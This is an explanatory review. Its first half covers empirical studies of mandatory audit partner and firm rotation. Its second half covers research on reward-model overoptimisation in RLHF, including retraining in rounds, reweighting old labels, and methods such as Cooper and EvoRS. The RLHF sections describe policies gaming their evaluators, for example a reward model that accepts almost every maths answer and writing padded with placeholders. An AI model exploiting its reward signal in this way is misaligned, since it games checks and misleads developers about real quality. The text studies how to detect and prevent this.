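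Horton and colleagues studied 1,100 yearly observations of 227 non-financial companies from 2006 to 2012. The law forced 150 partner changes in this sample, 74 within the same audit firm and 76 together with a change of firm. Years in which a company changed its partner or firm voluntarily were left out. The main regression was

accounting measure = α₀ + α₁ × (new partner) + α₂ × (new firm) + controls

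"New partner" equals 1 in every year with a forced partner change, including years when the firm changed too. "New firm" equals 1 only when the firm changed. A change of partner alone shifts the measure by α₁, and a change of firm shifts it by α₁ + α₂, so α₂ measures what replacing the firm adds to replacing the partner. The regression controls for size, debt, growth, profitability and other characteristics. It also includes a separate constant for each company and each year, so it compares each company with itself over time and removes anything that affected all companies in the same year.

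The table gives the results as percentages of total assets. Lower figures count as a sign of better audits, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Measure (absolute size) | Average in the sample | Effect of a new partner | Added effect of a new firm | New partner and new firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal working capital accruals | 10.1 | −3.6 | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| Accruals that cash flows and other basic figures do not explain | 3.8 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
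| Growth in unpaid customer bills that revenue does not explain | 4.9 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

All three effects of a new partner are statistically significant, at 36%, 26% and 26% of the averages. Changing the firm as well added no benefit on any measure, and it made the accounts significantly worse on the first.

These figures do not simply reflect more cautious accounting, a possibility that made the earlier Italian results hard to interpret. When Horton and colleagues separated profit-raising from profit-lowering working capital accruals, a new partner went with a reduction of about 3% of assets in each. A new firm's added effect was an increase that came almost entirely from profit-raising accruals. This suggests the increase was not mainly due to incoming firms forcing companies to write down overvalued assets, which would raise the measure while improving the accounts.

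Investors' reactions followed a similar pattern. The earnings response coefficient rose by about 2.6 in years with a new partner, but a change of firm lowered it by about 3.6, more than offsetting the gain. When Horton and colleagues compared only the year of a change with the year before it, the coefficient did not differ significantly for either kind of rotation. The accounting measures still improved in this narrower comparison, by 27% to 33%.

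The partner effect is still less certain than it looks from those percentages. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the 3.6-point fall in the first measure could plausibly be anything from about one point to six. The fall shrank to 1.6 points, and was only marginally significant, when Horton and colleagues removed every company that had voluntarily changed its partner or firm during the period. Also, 38 of the 74 partner changes within a firm happened in 2006, when the new rule immediately applied to partners who had already served six years or more, so half the evidence comes from the end of unusually long relationships.

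The improvement also seems to have been brief. Horton and colleagues found no significant difference in the year after a partner change. A new partner may be most careful at the start, but lasting changes in how a company values its stock or unpaid bills should have been visible for more than a year.

### The threat of a new firm

Horton and colleagues offer two explanations, with opposite implications for regulators. The first is that a new partner improves the audit whether or not the firm changes, but a new firm's unfamiliarity with the client cancels the improvement. If so, a country that already has partner rotation would gain nothing from adding firm rotation.

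In the second, partner rotation works only because the firm will also have to rotate. A new partner who finds a colleague's mistake has reasons to leave it alone, since correcting it could hurt the firm's reputation and annoy the client. If the firm expects to keep the client indefinitely, the mistake may never be discovered by anyone else. In Italy, though, a rival firm will take over a few years later and may demand the correction. Both the new partner and the old one could then look careless, so it is safer for the new partner to correct the mistake now.

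Every Italian listed company was under both rules, so Horton and colleagues could not observe partner rotation without the threat of a new firm. If the coming handover made auditors more careful, the accounts should have improved shortly before it. In additional tests, the researchers found some sign of smaller abnormal accruals in an audit firm's last year from 1993 to 2005, when only firm rotation was compulsory, but no such sign when both rules applied. This weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a partner might be more careful in all three remaining years, and then the last would not stand out.

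The double rule also means that a partner who takes over after six years can stay for only three, because the whole firm must then leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at Italian companies whose partners had less time left on the audit. They argue that such partners can expect less return from the work, do not receive enough of their predecessor's unwritten knowledge, and face too little monitoring from their successor. The last point contradicts the second explanation, which depends on the successor's scrutiny being a serious threat.

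The short-horizon result also seems to contradict the partner effect, since many of the new partners whom Horton and colleagues associate with better accounts had only three years to serve. Both findings could hold if new partners checked carefully in their first year and then did less. The absence of any improvement in the second year fits this explanation, but would also be expected if the first-year effect were due to chance.

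Other European countries could provide the comparison that Italy lacks. European Union law required partner rotation before it began requiring firm rotation in 2016. If the threat of a new firm makes partner changes effective, those changes should have improved accounts more after 2016 than before, at least in countries where companies cannot easily extend the firm's tenure.

### Confidential records from the United States

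The United States requires audit partners to rotate but not audit firms. A lead partner runs the audit and a review partner checks it, and each must leave the audit after five years. Until 2017 companies did not have to disclose who these partners were, so most earlier American studies were small. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, used confidential data from the American audit regulator that included the partners' names, hours and fees.

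The data covered about 3,300 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor reports that the data included 2,385 mandatory partner changes, about 32 times the number of within-firm partner changes in the Italian study. The 2017 working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, lists the measures of quality, which include abnormal accruals, later corrections of published accounts, warnings that a company might not survive, and faults that the regulator's inspectors found in the audits.

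Almost none of these measures changed over a partner's five years. The sample was large enough for the tests to detect a change in abnormal accruals as small as 0.09% of assets per year of tenure. If a new partner lowered abnormal accruals by 3.6% of assets in the first year only, as in the Italian estimate, a straight line fitted through the five years would rise by 0.72 percentage points a year, eight times the smallest detectable slope. The comparison is rough because the Italian figure refers to a different kind of accrual, but the tests would have been very unlikely to miss an effect of that size.

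The one exception was that companies announced more corrections of old accounts in the two years after a partner change. This could be a benefit of a fresh look, but a count of announcements doesn't separate mistakes the new partner caught from those the new partner missed. If a new partner takes over for the 2011 audit and the company announces in 2012 that its 2010 accounts were wrong, the new partner may have caught the predecessor's mistake. If the company announces in 2013 that its 2011 accounts were wrong, the new partner missed something.

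*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* looked at the second case, using partner changes collected by hand from company filings. It too found no sign of a fresh look. It found limited evidence that material misstatements were more likely after a partner change, particularly if the audit firm had not served the client for long. One would expect losing a partner to do the most damage then, because the rest of the team has had less time to learn about the client.

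### How audit firms soften the handover

A partner change can cost the audit firm money even when audit quality stays the same. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours and the lead partner's own hours rose in the first year after a change and then fell steadily, while fees dropped at first and recovered later. The new partner has to learn about the client, and the client uses the change to bargain, especially in cities where audit firms compete hard. The extra hours may have kept quality from falling when the previous partner's knowledge was lost.

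For large and complicated clients, audit firms choose the next partner well in advance, and the successor "shadows" the departing partner before taking over. Among these clients, total partner hours were higher in the old partner's last year and did not rise again after the change. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it makes the benefits of a fresh look harder to measure. If the successor is already asking questions during the old partner's last year, some of the benefit may appear before the official change, and comparing that year with the next will understate it.

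These precautions depend on resources. In *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) reported that partners at the Big 4 had difficulties in the first year after a change, while partners at smaller firms had them for at least three years. Problems also seemed greater in small offices and among auditors who did not specialise in the client's industry. Gipper and colleagues studied only large firms, which may be one reason they found so little harm.

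In the same data, when the lead and review partners left together, hours rose and fees fell, as they did after a change of firm but by much less. Companies were also more likely to announce a correction of old accounts in the first year. After a change of firm, inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit, which Gipper and colleagues attribute partly to unfamiliarity with the client. New auditors were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls. A fresh look could explain this, but no American law required these companies to change firms, and troubled companies may do so more often.

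Early partner changes raise the same difficulty. About 38% of the partner changes in the working paper came before the five-year limit, and in the year before such a change, clients were more likely to have accounts that later needed correcting. Some firms apparently remove a partner whose audits are going badly. If a study mixed these early departures with mandatory ones, rotation could appear to cause improvements that came from replacing a poor partner.

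### Audit adjustments in China and accounts in Taiwan

The most favourable evidence on partner rotation comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audit adjustments, the changes an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. They found better audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. Firth and colleagues also found, in 2012, that Chinese companies were more likely to receive an audit opinion with a reservation after mandatory partner rotation.

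An adjustment is a much more direct measure of the auditor's work than an abnormal accrual, because it shows something the auditor changed. But the number of adjustments also depends on managers' draft figures. If managers test a new partner with more aggressive figures, the partner may make more corrections without being stricter than the last one. Such testing would less plausibly explain better audits in the old partner's final year, when managers already know what that partner will accept.

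*Mandatory audit-partner rotation, audit quality and market perception* (Chi, Huang and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that mandatory partner rotation improved companies' financial reporting in Taiwan. Two partners share responsibility for each audit in both Taiwan and China, but both had to rotate in Taiwan, while in China only one changed and the other could preserve knowledge of the client.

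### Whether departing auditors work harder

The Chinese study is the best field evidence for the embarrassment effect, the idea that auditors take more care when a successor will soon see their work. In the United States, by contrast, departing partners made no final effort to tidy up their work. They spent fewer hours on the client in their last two years than in the three before, according to Horton and colleagues' summary of a later version of the American study. That need not mean they took less care, since a partner who knows the client well can work faster, and quality did not fall.

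Evidence on changing whole audit firms is no more consistent, as the conflicting results on working hours in South Korea and Italy already suggest. *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, a dissertation covering several countries, found lower audit quality in the year before and the year after a mandatory change of auditor, although rotation rules seemed to improve audit markets on average. The dissertation suggests detailed handover files as a remedy. Hallman and colleagues (2018), however, found that auditors did better work when they knew their client was about to replace them. Those clients were leaving by choice, so the auditors may have had other reasons to be careful, such as fear of blame if the company later got into trouble.

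### Why the countries disagree

| | Italy, 2006–2012 | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners who must change | Lead partner, after six years | Lead and review partners, after five years each | One of two | Both |
| Firm rotation as well | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main measure | Accruals and revenue | Accruals, corrections, inspections and others | Audit adjustments | Financial reporting |
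| Result of partner rotation | Better in the first year | No clear improvement | Better around the change | No improvement |

Horton and colleagues note that the American result is consistent with their second explanation, because partner rotation achieved little in a country where no rival firm was due to take over. The Taiwanese result is also consistent with it, but the Chinese result is not, because partner rotation seems to have improved audits in China without any compulsory change of firm. The threat of a new firm may strengthen the effect of a partner change, but it cannot be necessary everywhere.

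Continuity could explain why the results differed between China, where one partner stayed, and Taiwan, where both left, but not why rotation brought no clear improvement in the United States, where the lead and review partners usually leave at different times.

A more promising explanation is that audit quality differed between the two countries to begin with. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to decline much in the United States, where inspections and lawsuits already keep partners careful, so a new partner finds little to correct. Italy's litigation risk is less than half as high, and its 2006 rule removed partners who may have been in place for much longer than five years. If this explanation is right, most of the Italian improvement should come from the 38 partner changes of 2006, and the 36 later changes should have effects more like those in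 the United States.

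## Controlled experiments on retraining a reward model in rounds

Researchers retraining a reward model can choose which old records the new model learns from, then repeat the training with a different selection. Nobody can run a similar test on an audit, because a new audit partner inherits the firm's files and can't redo the same audit without having seen them.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

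Gao and colleagues argued that the gold score falls once the policy's answers no longer resemble the starting policy's answers, which the reward model learned from. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

The new answers are not a random selection either. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the change in the policy as an exponential tilt. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the policy that earns the highest training reward has

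probability now ∝ probability at the start × exp(score ÷ λ)

If λ is 0.5, an answer that the reward model scores one point too high becomes about seven times (e²) as common, relative to other answers, as it should be. The policy's new answers therefore cluster where the reward model overestimates scores the most.

More comparisons between the starting policy's answers may not improve the reward model. Suppose that an answer's true quality depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals 6L − L². Quality is 5 at 100 words and 8 at 200, peaks at 9 at 300 words, and falls to 5 at 500 and 0 at 600. The starting policy writes only answers of 100 or 200 words, and the reward model's score can only be a linear function of length. The best-fitting line rises by three points per hundred words, so the model scores a worthless 600-word answer 12 points higher than a good 200-word one.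 More comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers would not change this line.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument. Let r₁ be the reward model that best predicts annotators' choices between the starting policy's answers, and r₂ the one that best predicts their choices between the current policy's answers. By definition,

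error of r₁ on current answers ≥ error of r₂ on current answers

With unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers, a trained reward model gets closer to r₁, not r₂. This problem disappears only if a single reward model can match the annotators on every kind of answer.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that many of their early policies at Anthropic recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the labelled data, where examples were scarce. Annotators had also been choosing the more harmful of two answers, so the labels showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply looked like. More labels of the same kind would not have provided that information, so Bai and colleagues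 planned to have annotators pick the best answer instead.

### The loop and its early use

Retraining in rounds is meant to move the labels to wherever the policy has gone:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. Annotators, or a gold evaluator in their place, mark the better answer.
3. The developer combines these labels with those from earlier rounds, or drops the old ones.
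4. The developer trains a new reward model on the result.
5. The developer optimises a policy against the new reward model, beginning either from the starting policy or from the previous round's, and returns to step 1.

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), researchers used a loop of this kind for summarisation in 2020. Bai and colleagues applied it to a general assistant with 52 billion parameters. They mixed new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models and then trained new policies. To check whether any benefit came merely from having more labels, they also tested two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from their original models. The other drew a third of its comparisons from those models, a third from best-of-n sampling, and a third from policies trained in earlier rounds. When the training settings were identical, human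 raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed dataset.

Retraining the reward model in rounds did not make its scores trustworthy, because human ratings still did not match the gains the reward models predicted. Choosing between answers also became harder as they improved. The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons from the original models but only 67% of those from the retrained policies.

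Keeping the old labels became common practice. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which trained agents to build towers in a simulated world, added the second round of labels to the first. The textbook treatment in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fits the reward model to every label collected so far.

### Four rounds under different rules

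Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether such choices matter. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold evaluator that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of chatbot requests, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very light KL penalty. The gold evaluator scored the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most conditions with eight random seeds and one condition with four.

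In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score beyond that point, however the researchers combined the labels. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, although the gains flattened after about three rounds.

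Keeping all the labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using an equal-sized sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest labels. In their introduction, Wolf and colleagues describe the advantage of keeping all the labels as dramatic, but in their results section they say more cautiously that the other two methods did not quite match it.

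They also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old labels. They trained the policy on the average of all the reward models' scores, on the lowest of those scores, or on the output of a single model made by averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither kind of averaging did noticeably better than the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average score or the lowest score worked much better, and both came close to keeping all the labels. These two methods take more compute during policy training because every old reward model has to score every answer.

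Some overoptimisation remained under every rule. Wolf and colleagues put the reward model's and the gold evaluator's scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions, not just their averages. In every round, the policy came close to the answers in the labelled data, and then the mismatch between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence. Each new reward model was accurate over a wider range than the last, but the policy still moved beyond that range.

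Theory doesn't guarantee that further rounds would fully solve the problem either. The loop would settle if retraining a reward model on the answers of a policy optimised against it left the reward model unchanged. By a known theorem, repeated retraining converges to such a point under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model makes only a small change in the policy's answers, but Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

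### A new evaluator with or without the old records

Wolf and colleagues started every round's reward model from the same base model with a new, randomly initialized output layer. The reward model was therefore equally new whether it was trained on all the labels or only the latest, and only the training data differed. Studies of audit-firm rotation cannot separate the effect of a new auditor from the effect of the records it has.

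The length example shows what old records can add. Suppose the reward model can now fit a curve, aL − bL², with L in hundreds of words. The old comparisons between 100 and 200 words give a − 3b = 3. After the policy has moved to 500 and 600 words, new comparisons give a − 11b = −5. Infinitely many curves satisfy either equation alone, but together they give a = 6 and b = 1. This is the true curve, which peaks at 300 words, even though no labelled answer had that length. A straight-line reward model fitted only to the new labels would slope downwards everywhere and push the policy towards empty answers.

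But the experiment also changed the number of labels. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the labels had 4,000 comparisons, while one trained on only the newest had 1,000. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test of whether old records themselves help, and it had only a slight advantage. Most of the benefit of keeping everything may therefore have come from having more labels.

The datasets were also small enough that the number of labels mattered more than usual. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the same data gave no better gold score than one, but four times as much data did. Wolf and colleagues used different models, so the threshold may differ, but the reward models they trained on only the newest labels may have had too few. Training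 one on 4,000 new labels of the latest policy's answers would show how much the old labels are worth. The advice for a developer on a budget would not change, because old labels are free to reuse while new ones cost money.

Bai and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that a mixture of old and new labels beat old labels alone. Wolf and colleagues found that a mixture slightly beat new labels alone. The studies used very different models, but in both, labels from several stages of training did better than labels from one.

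### Restarting or continuing the policy

A refresh changes the evaluator, but the policy may keep what it learned from the old one. To test this, Wolf and colleagues compared two conditions using the same equal-sized sample of labels. The policy improved every round when it restarted from the original model. When it continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. These results are hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the last round was the best under every method.

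This is probably because a heavily optimised policy produces little variety. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy writes. If the policy writes a good kind of answer once in 100,000 attempts, and each training batch contains 256 answers, that kind will appear about once in 390 batches, so even a better evaluator can rarely reward it. Low variety also makes the next round of labels less informative, because the two answers in a comparison may be nearly identical. Bai and colleagues shared this concern and collected labels from several stages of training at once.

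Restarting discards the computation used to train the previous policy, and every round has to repeat the same learning. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started some policies partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. These policies improved steadily on average, particularly with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

### Retraining on reweighted old labels

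Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives more weight to old comparisons whose two answers the current policy is more likely to write.

The weight follows from how a comparison enters the data. Someone draws a prompt, the starting policy writes answers A and B, and an annotator prefers A. The probability of all this is

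P(prompt) × P₁(A) × P₁(B) × P(A preferred to B)

where P₁ is the starting policy's probability of writing an answer. If the current policy, with probabilities P₂, had written the answers, the prompts and the annotators' tastes would be the same. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels those two terms and leaves

weight = [P₂(A) ÷ P₁(A)] × [P₂(B) ÷ P₁(B)]

For example, a policy might start by writing short answers 80% of the time and long answers 20%, and later reverse those proportions. If the relative probabilities of answers within each kind stay the same, each long answer becomes four times as likely as before and each short answer a quarter as likely. With 1,000 old comparisons, the weights are then as follows.

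| Answers compared | Old comparisons | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and short | 640 | 1/16 | 40 |
| Short and long | 320 | 1 | 320 |
| Long and long | 40 | 16 | 640 |

The totals match what 1,000 comparisons from the current policy would contain on average. But 40 comparisons now carry 64% of the weight, so a few mistaken labels among them could mislead the reward model. The reweighted data are equivalent to only about 95 equally weighted comparisons, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares.

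Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy. Their upper bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and one term in the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 16, keeping that term unchanged would take 256 times as many labels.

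The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. A gold evaluator with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of answers and later judged the policies. The table shows how often the evaluator preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
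| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and each of the other rows is from a single seed. In the one run that Ackermann and colleagues timed, retraining twice lengthened the process by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

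It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL penalty's reference point from the starting policy to the current one, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, the policy trained with a fixed reward model won 59.6% of comparisons, and the one trained with the full method and two retrainings won 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, about eight of the 12 points gained by the full method.

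The weights were also almost equal. Real answers contain many words, so the probability ratios become enormous, and Ackermann and colleagues reduced them by raising each weight to the power 0.001. This would turn the weights of 16 and 1/16 in the example into 1.003 and 0.997. Even a pair of answers that had become a billion times less likely would keep a weight of 0.98. When they tried other powers up to 0.03, win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, again with one seed each. That spread is as large as the remaining four points that the weights could explain. The experiments lack a comparison with a reward model retrained on the same labels with equal weights.

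Reweighting cannot supply an example that nobody collected, whatever power is used. If no labelled answer contains a new exploit, the reward model cannot learn from the labels that the exploit is bad. This is true even though the formula always works in theory, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every labelled answer, which rules out labels on answers from unknown models.

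Ackermann and colleagues kept training the same policy after each retraining of the reward model, and it improved, whereas Wolf and colleagues' continued policies collapsed. Both results can be right. Ackermann and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of labels from the start and a KL penalty nominally 500 times as heavy, so their policies had probably overoptimised less when the reward model changed. Continuing a policy seems dangerous mainly once it has overoptimised.

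### What a simulated judge leaves out

In both experiments, the gold evaluator supplied the labels and scored the results. That evaluator is itself a reward model and makes errors. If it overrates some kind of answer, the smaller reward model learns to overrate it too during retraining, and the policy produces more of it. The gold score then rises, which counts as an improvement in the experiment even though a person might see an exploit. For example, both of the sample summaries that Ackermann and colleagues print from their method end by asking for advice. The Reddit posts did ask for advice, so this may be good summarising, but it may also be a habit that the gold evaluator overrates, and the gold score would be high in either case.

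A gold evaluator is also more consistent than human annotators, and its labels are free. Ackermann and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, while human annotators often disagree with one another. The gold evaluator's scoring standard stays the same from round to round. These experiments therefore can't show how many rounds are worth paying for, or whether annotators would become easier to mislead as the policy's answers grew more polished.

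Results with a different judge are somewhat reassuring. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, to label and judge summaries, retraining twice raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. However, the same model still did both jobs. Bai and colleagues' study, which used human raters, remains better evidence that retraining on the policy's newer answers helps real people, although it did not test dropping the old labels or continuing the old policy.

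Evidence from larger models covers only part of Wolf and colleagues' comparison. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the Claude and Llama 2 projects both reported significant gains from repeated retraining, but that outsiders cannot see all their data and training details. The closest public test is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with simulated feedback. After every 25,600 choices, one of its methods trained a new reward model on all the choices so far and restarted the policy from the original model. This method did much better than a single round with the same number of choices, so the advantage did not come from extra labels.

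That is the combination Wolf and colleagues found most reliable, here with a policy more than 20 times as large. The simulator also sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which makes them noisy like human choices. But Asghari and colleagues wanted to use fewer labels, not to study overoptimisation, and they used this method mainly as a step towards continuous updating. They did not try it with only the newest labels or with a policy that carried on from the previous round. No published experiment seems to have tested either choice separately at that scale.

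## Training runs that update the evaluator as the policy learns

Retraining in rounds can leave the evaluator unchanged for thousands of training steps, but a policy can find an exploit and use it widely in far fewer. Several research groups have therefore tried updating the evaluator every few steps within a single run. Collecting human labels that often would be slow and expensive, so these groups mostly get corrections from rules or other language models.

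### What an update can and cannot correct

An update helps only if it brings in information that the evaluator lacks. Fresh human labels, an answer key and another model's opinion can all supply it, but each has errors of its own. For any answer,

evaluator's score − true quality = (evaluator's score − source's score) + (source's score − true quality)

Updating an evaluator can shrink the gap between its scores and those of the model used to correct it, but not the gap between that second model's scores and the correct ones. Suppose the evaluator gives a story 9 out of 10, the second model gives it 7, and the story deserves 4. A perfect update lowers the evaluator's score to 7, which is still three points too high.

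Human labels and answer keys also miss some errors. Annotators get tired, and an answer key gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Using a language model to correct the evaluator carries a particular risk, because the two may make the same errors. Developers train most such models on similar text and often on similar preferences. If both models overrate confident prose with invented statistics, the update will not fix that exploit.

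Four recent experiments update the evaluator without collecting new human labels during training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer keys to maths problems. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) use language models. Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) deals with video and reuses existing preference data.

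| | Cooper | EvoRS | Dynalize | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths | Writing and roleplay | Counselling and short stories | Video |
| What changes | The reward model | Criteria, scoring methods and how scores combine | Penalties subtracted from a fixed reward model's score | The last layers of the reward model |
| Source of new information | Answer key | GPT-5.4 | GLM 5.2 | Real videos already sorted into better and worse |
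| When it changes | Every training step | Every five steps, if a change passes the check | Up to one new penalty every five steps | Ten updates before each update of the video generator |
| Check before use | A program checks the training examples | Replay on recent answers | Examples from two prompts, and a check for duplicates | None |

### Cooper: correcting a reward model with an answer key

With answer keys available, the simplest reward would come from a program that compares the policy's final answer with the key. Such programs are strict about format. In a test of one program, Math-Verify, 96% of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all the correct solutions. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. It classified 89% of solutions correctly, compared with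 80% for Math-Verify, but a policy can learn to exploit a reward model.

Cooper combines the two. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model scores each one from 0 to 1, and training makes the solutions that beat their group's average more likely.
2. Math-Verify finds the solutions with correct final answers, and the system picks one at random.
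3. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-Verify confirms that the answer is wrong, and if it isn't, the model tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair, using the Bradley–Terry formula to widen the gap between the correct solution and the spoiled one.

If the system can't build a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem when updating the reward model.

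The main comparison used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and MATH500, a test of 500 maths problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% after about step 120, while the average training reward jumped to nearly 1, which means the reward model was accepting almost every answer. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%.

The paper's results table shows a much larger collapse for the policy trained with the fixed reward model, to 29.70% on MATH500, perhaps because the table reports a later point in training. It also lists that run's average over five maths tests as 38.91%, although the five scores average 29.17%. The size of the collapse is therefore uncertain, but by either account the policy ended below the 54.63% it scored before training.

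Cooper scored only slightly higher than a policy trained on Math-Verify's verdicts alone, which reached 57.55% on MATH500 and averaged 57.48% over the five tests, against Cooper's average of 58.02%. Cooper's half-point lead on MATH500 amounts to two or three problems. Its lead was also half a point with a second base model, 42.69% against 42.19%, but Hong and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance could explain both leads. Updating made an exploitable reward model usable for training, but Cooper can't run without an answer key, and a developer with one for every problem could have done almost as well without any reward model.

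It's also unclear why the updates worked. The wrong solutions in the training pairs are corrupted versions of correct ones, not the outputs that the fixed reward model had wrongly scored highly, so the reward model is never trained on an exploit labeled "wrong". Frequent changes may keep any one exploit from working for long, or the pairs may train the reward model to focus on the final answer. The method also depends on catching exploits early. If the policy no longer produces correct solutions to a problem, there is nothing to build a pair from, and the updates stop when they are most needed.

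The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not make it worse overall. But the fixed reward model had scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy still exploited it. Accuracy on a standard test set is a poor predictor of how well an evaluator will resist exploitation during training.

### EvoRS: revising the whole scoring system

Stories and roleplay have no answer key, so developers often have a language model score them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Li and colleagues start with a single rubric and a 27-billion-parameter judge, then let another model redesign the scoring while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains.

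Every five steps, an agent running on GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores. It looks for exploits that score well, faults that the rubric misses, and scores too close together to provide a useful training signal. It can then propose several alternative changes, or none. A change might reword a criterion, write criteria for each prompt, add a checklist or a penalty, or alter how the parts combine into one score.

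GPT-5.4 proposes changes to the evaluator but doesn't score the policy's answers itself. The system tests each proposal by applying it and the current version to the same recent answers. By default, these answers come from 12 prompts, chosen at random or for their low, high or widely spread scores. A proposal fails if it causes errors, noticeably worsens any of six diagnostic measures, or leaves too little difference between scores. Among those that pass, the system picks the one that best fixes the fault without lowering the scores of good answers. It keeps the current version if no proposal beats it.

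In one writing run, many highly scored answers contained unfilled placeholders or labels stating their own word count. At step 15 the system added a penalty that multiplies the rest of the score:

final score = score for quality × penalty factor

The factor is never above 1. An answer with a quality score of 0.8 and a factor of 0.5 would get 0.4. At step 50, GPT-5.4 proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but the system rejected it because the replay showed that it would narrow the spread of scores. At step 60, the system rejected a penalty for mixed alphabets that also penalized legitimate technical text.

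The table compares the results with those of other evaluators used on the same policy and prompts. Quality is the average score out of 100 from three outside judges: GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2. The exploit rate is the share of written answers, or of roleplay turns, that show faults from a set list. Li and colleagues drew up the list before comparing methods and withheld it from GPT-5.4.

| Evaluator | Writing quality | Writing exploit rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay exploit rate |
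|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Rubric that gains criteria during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| New criteria for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

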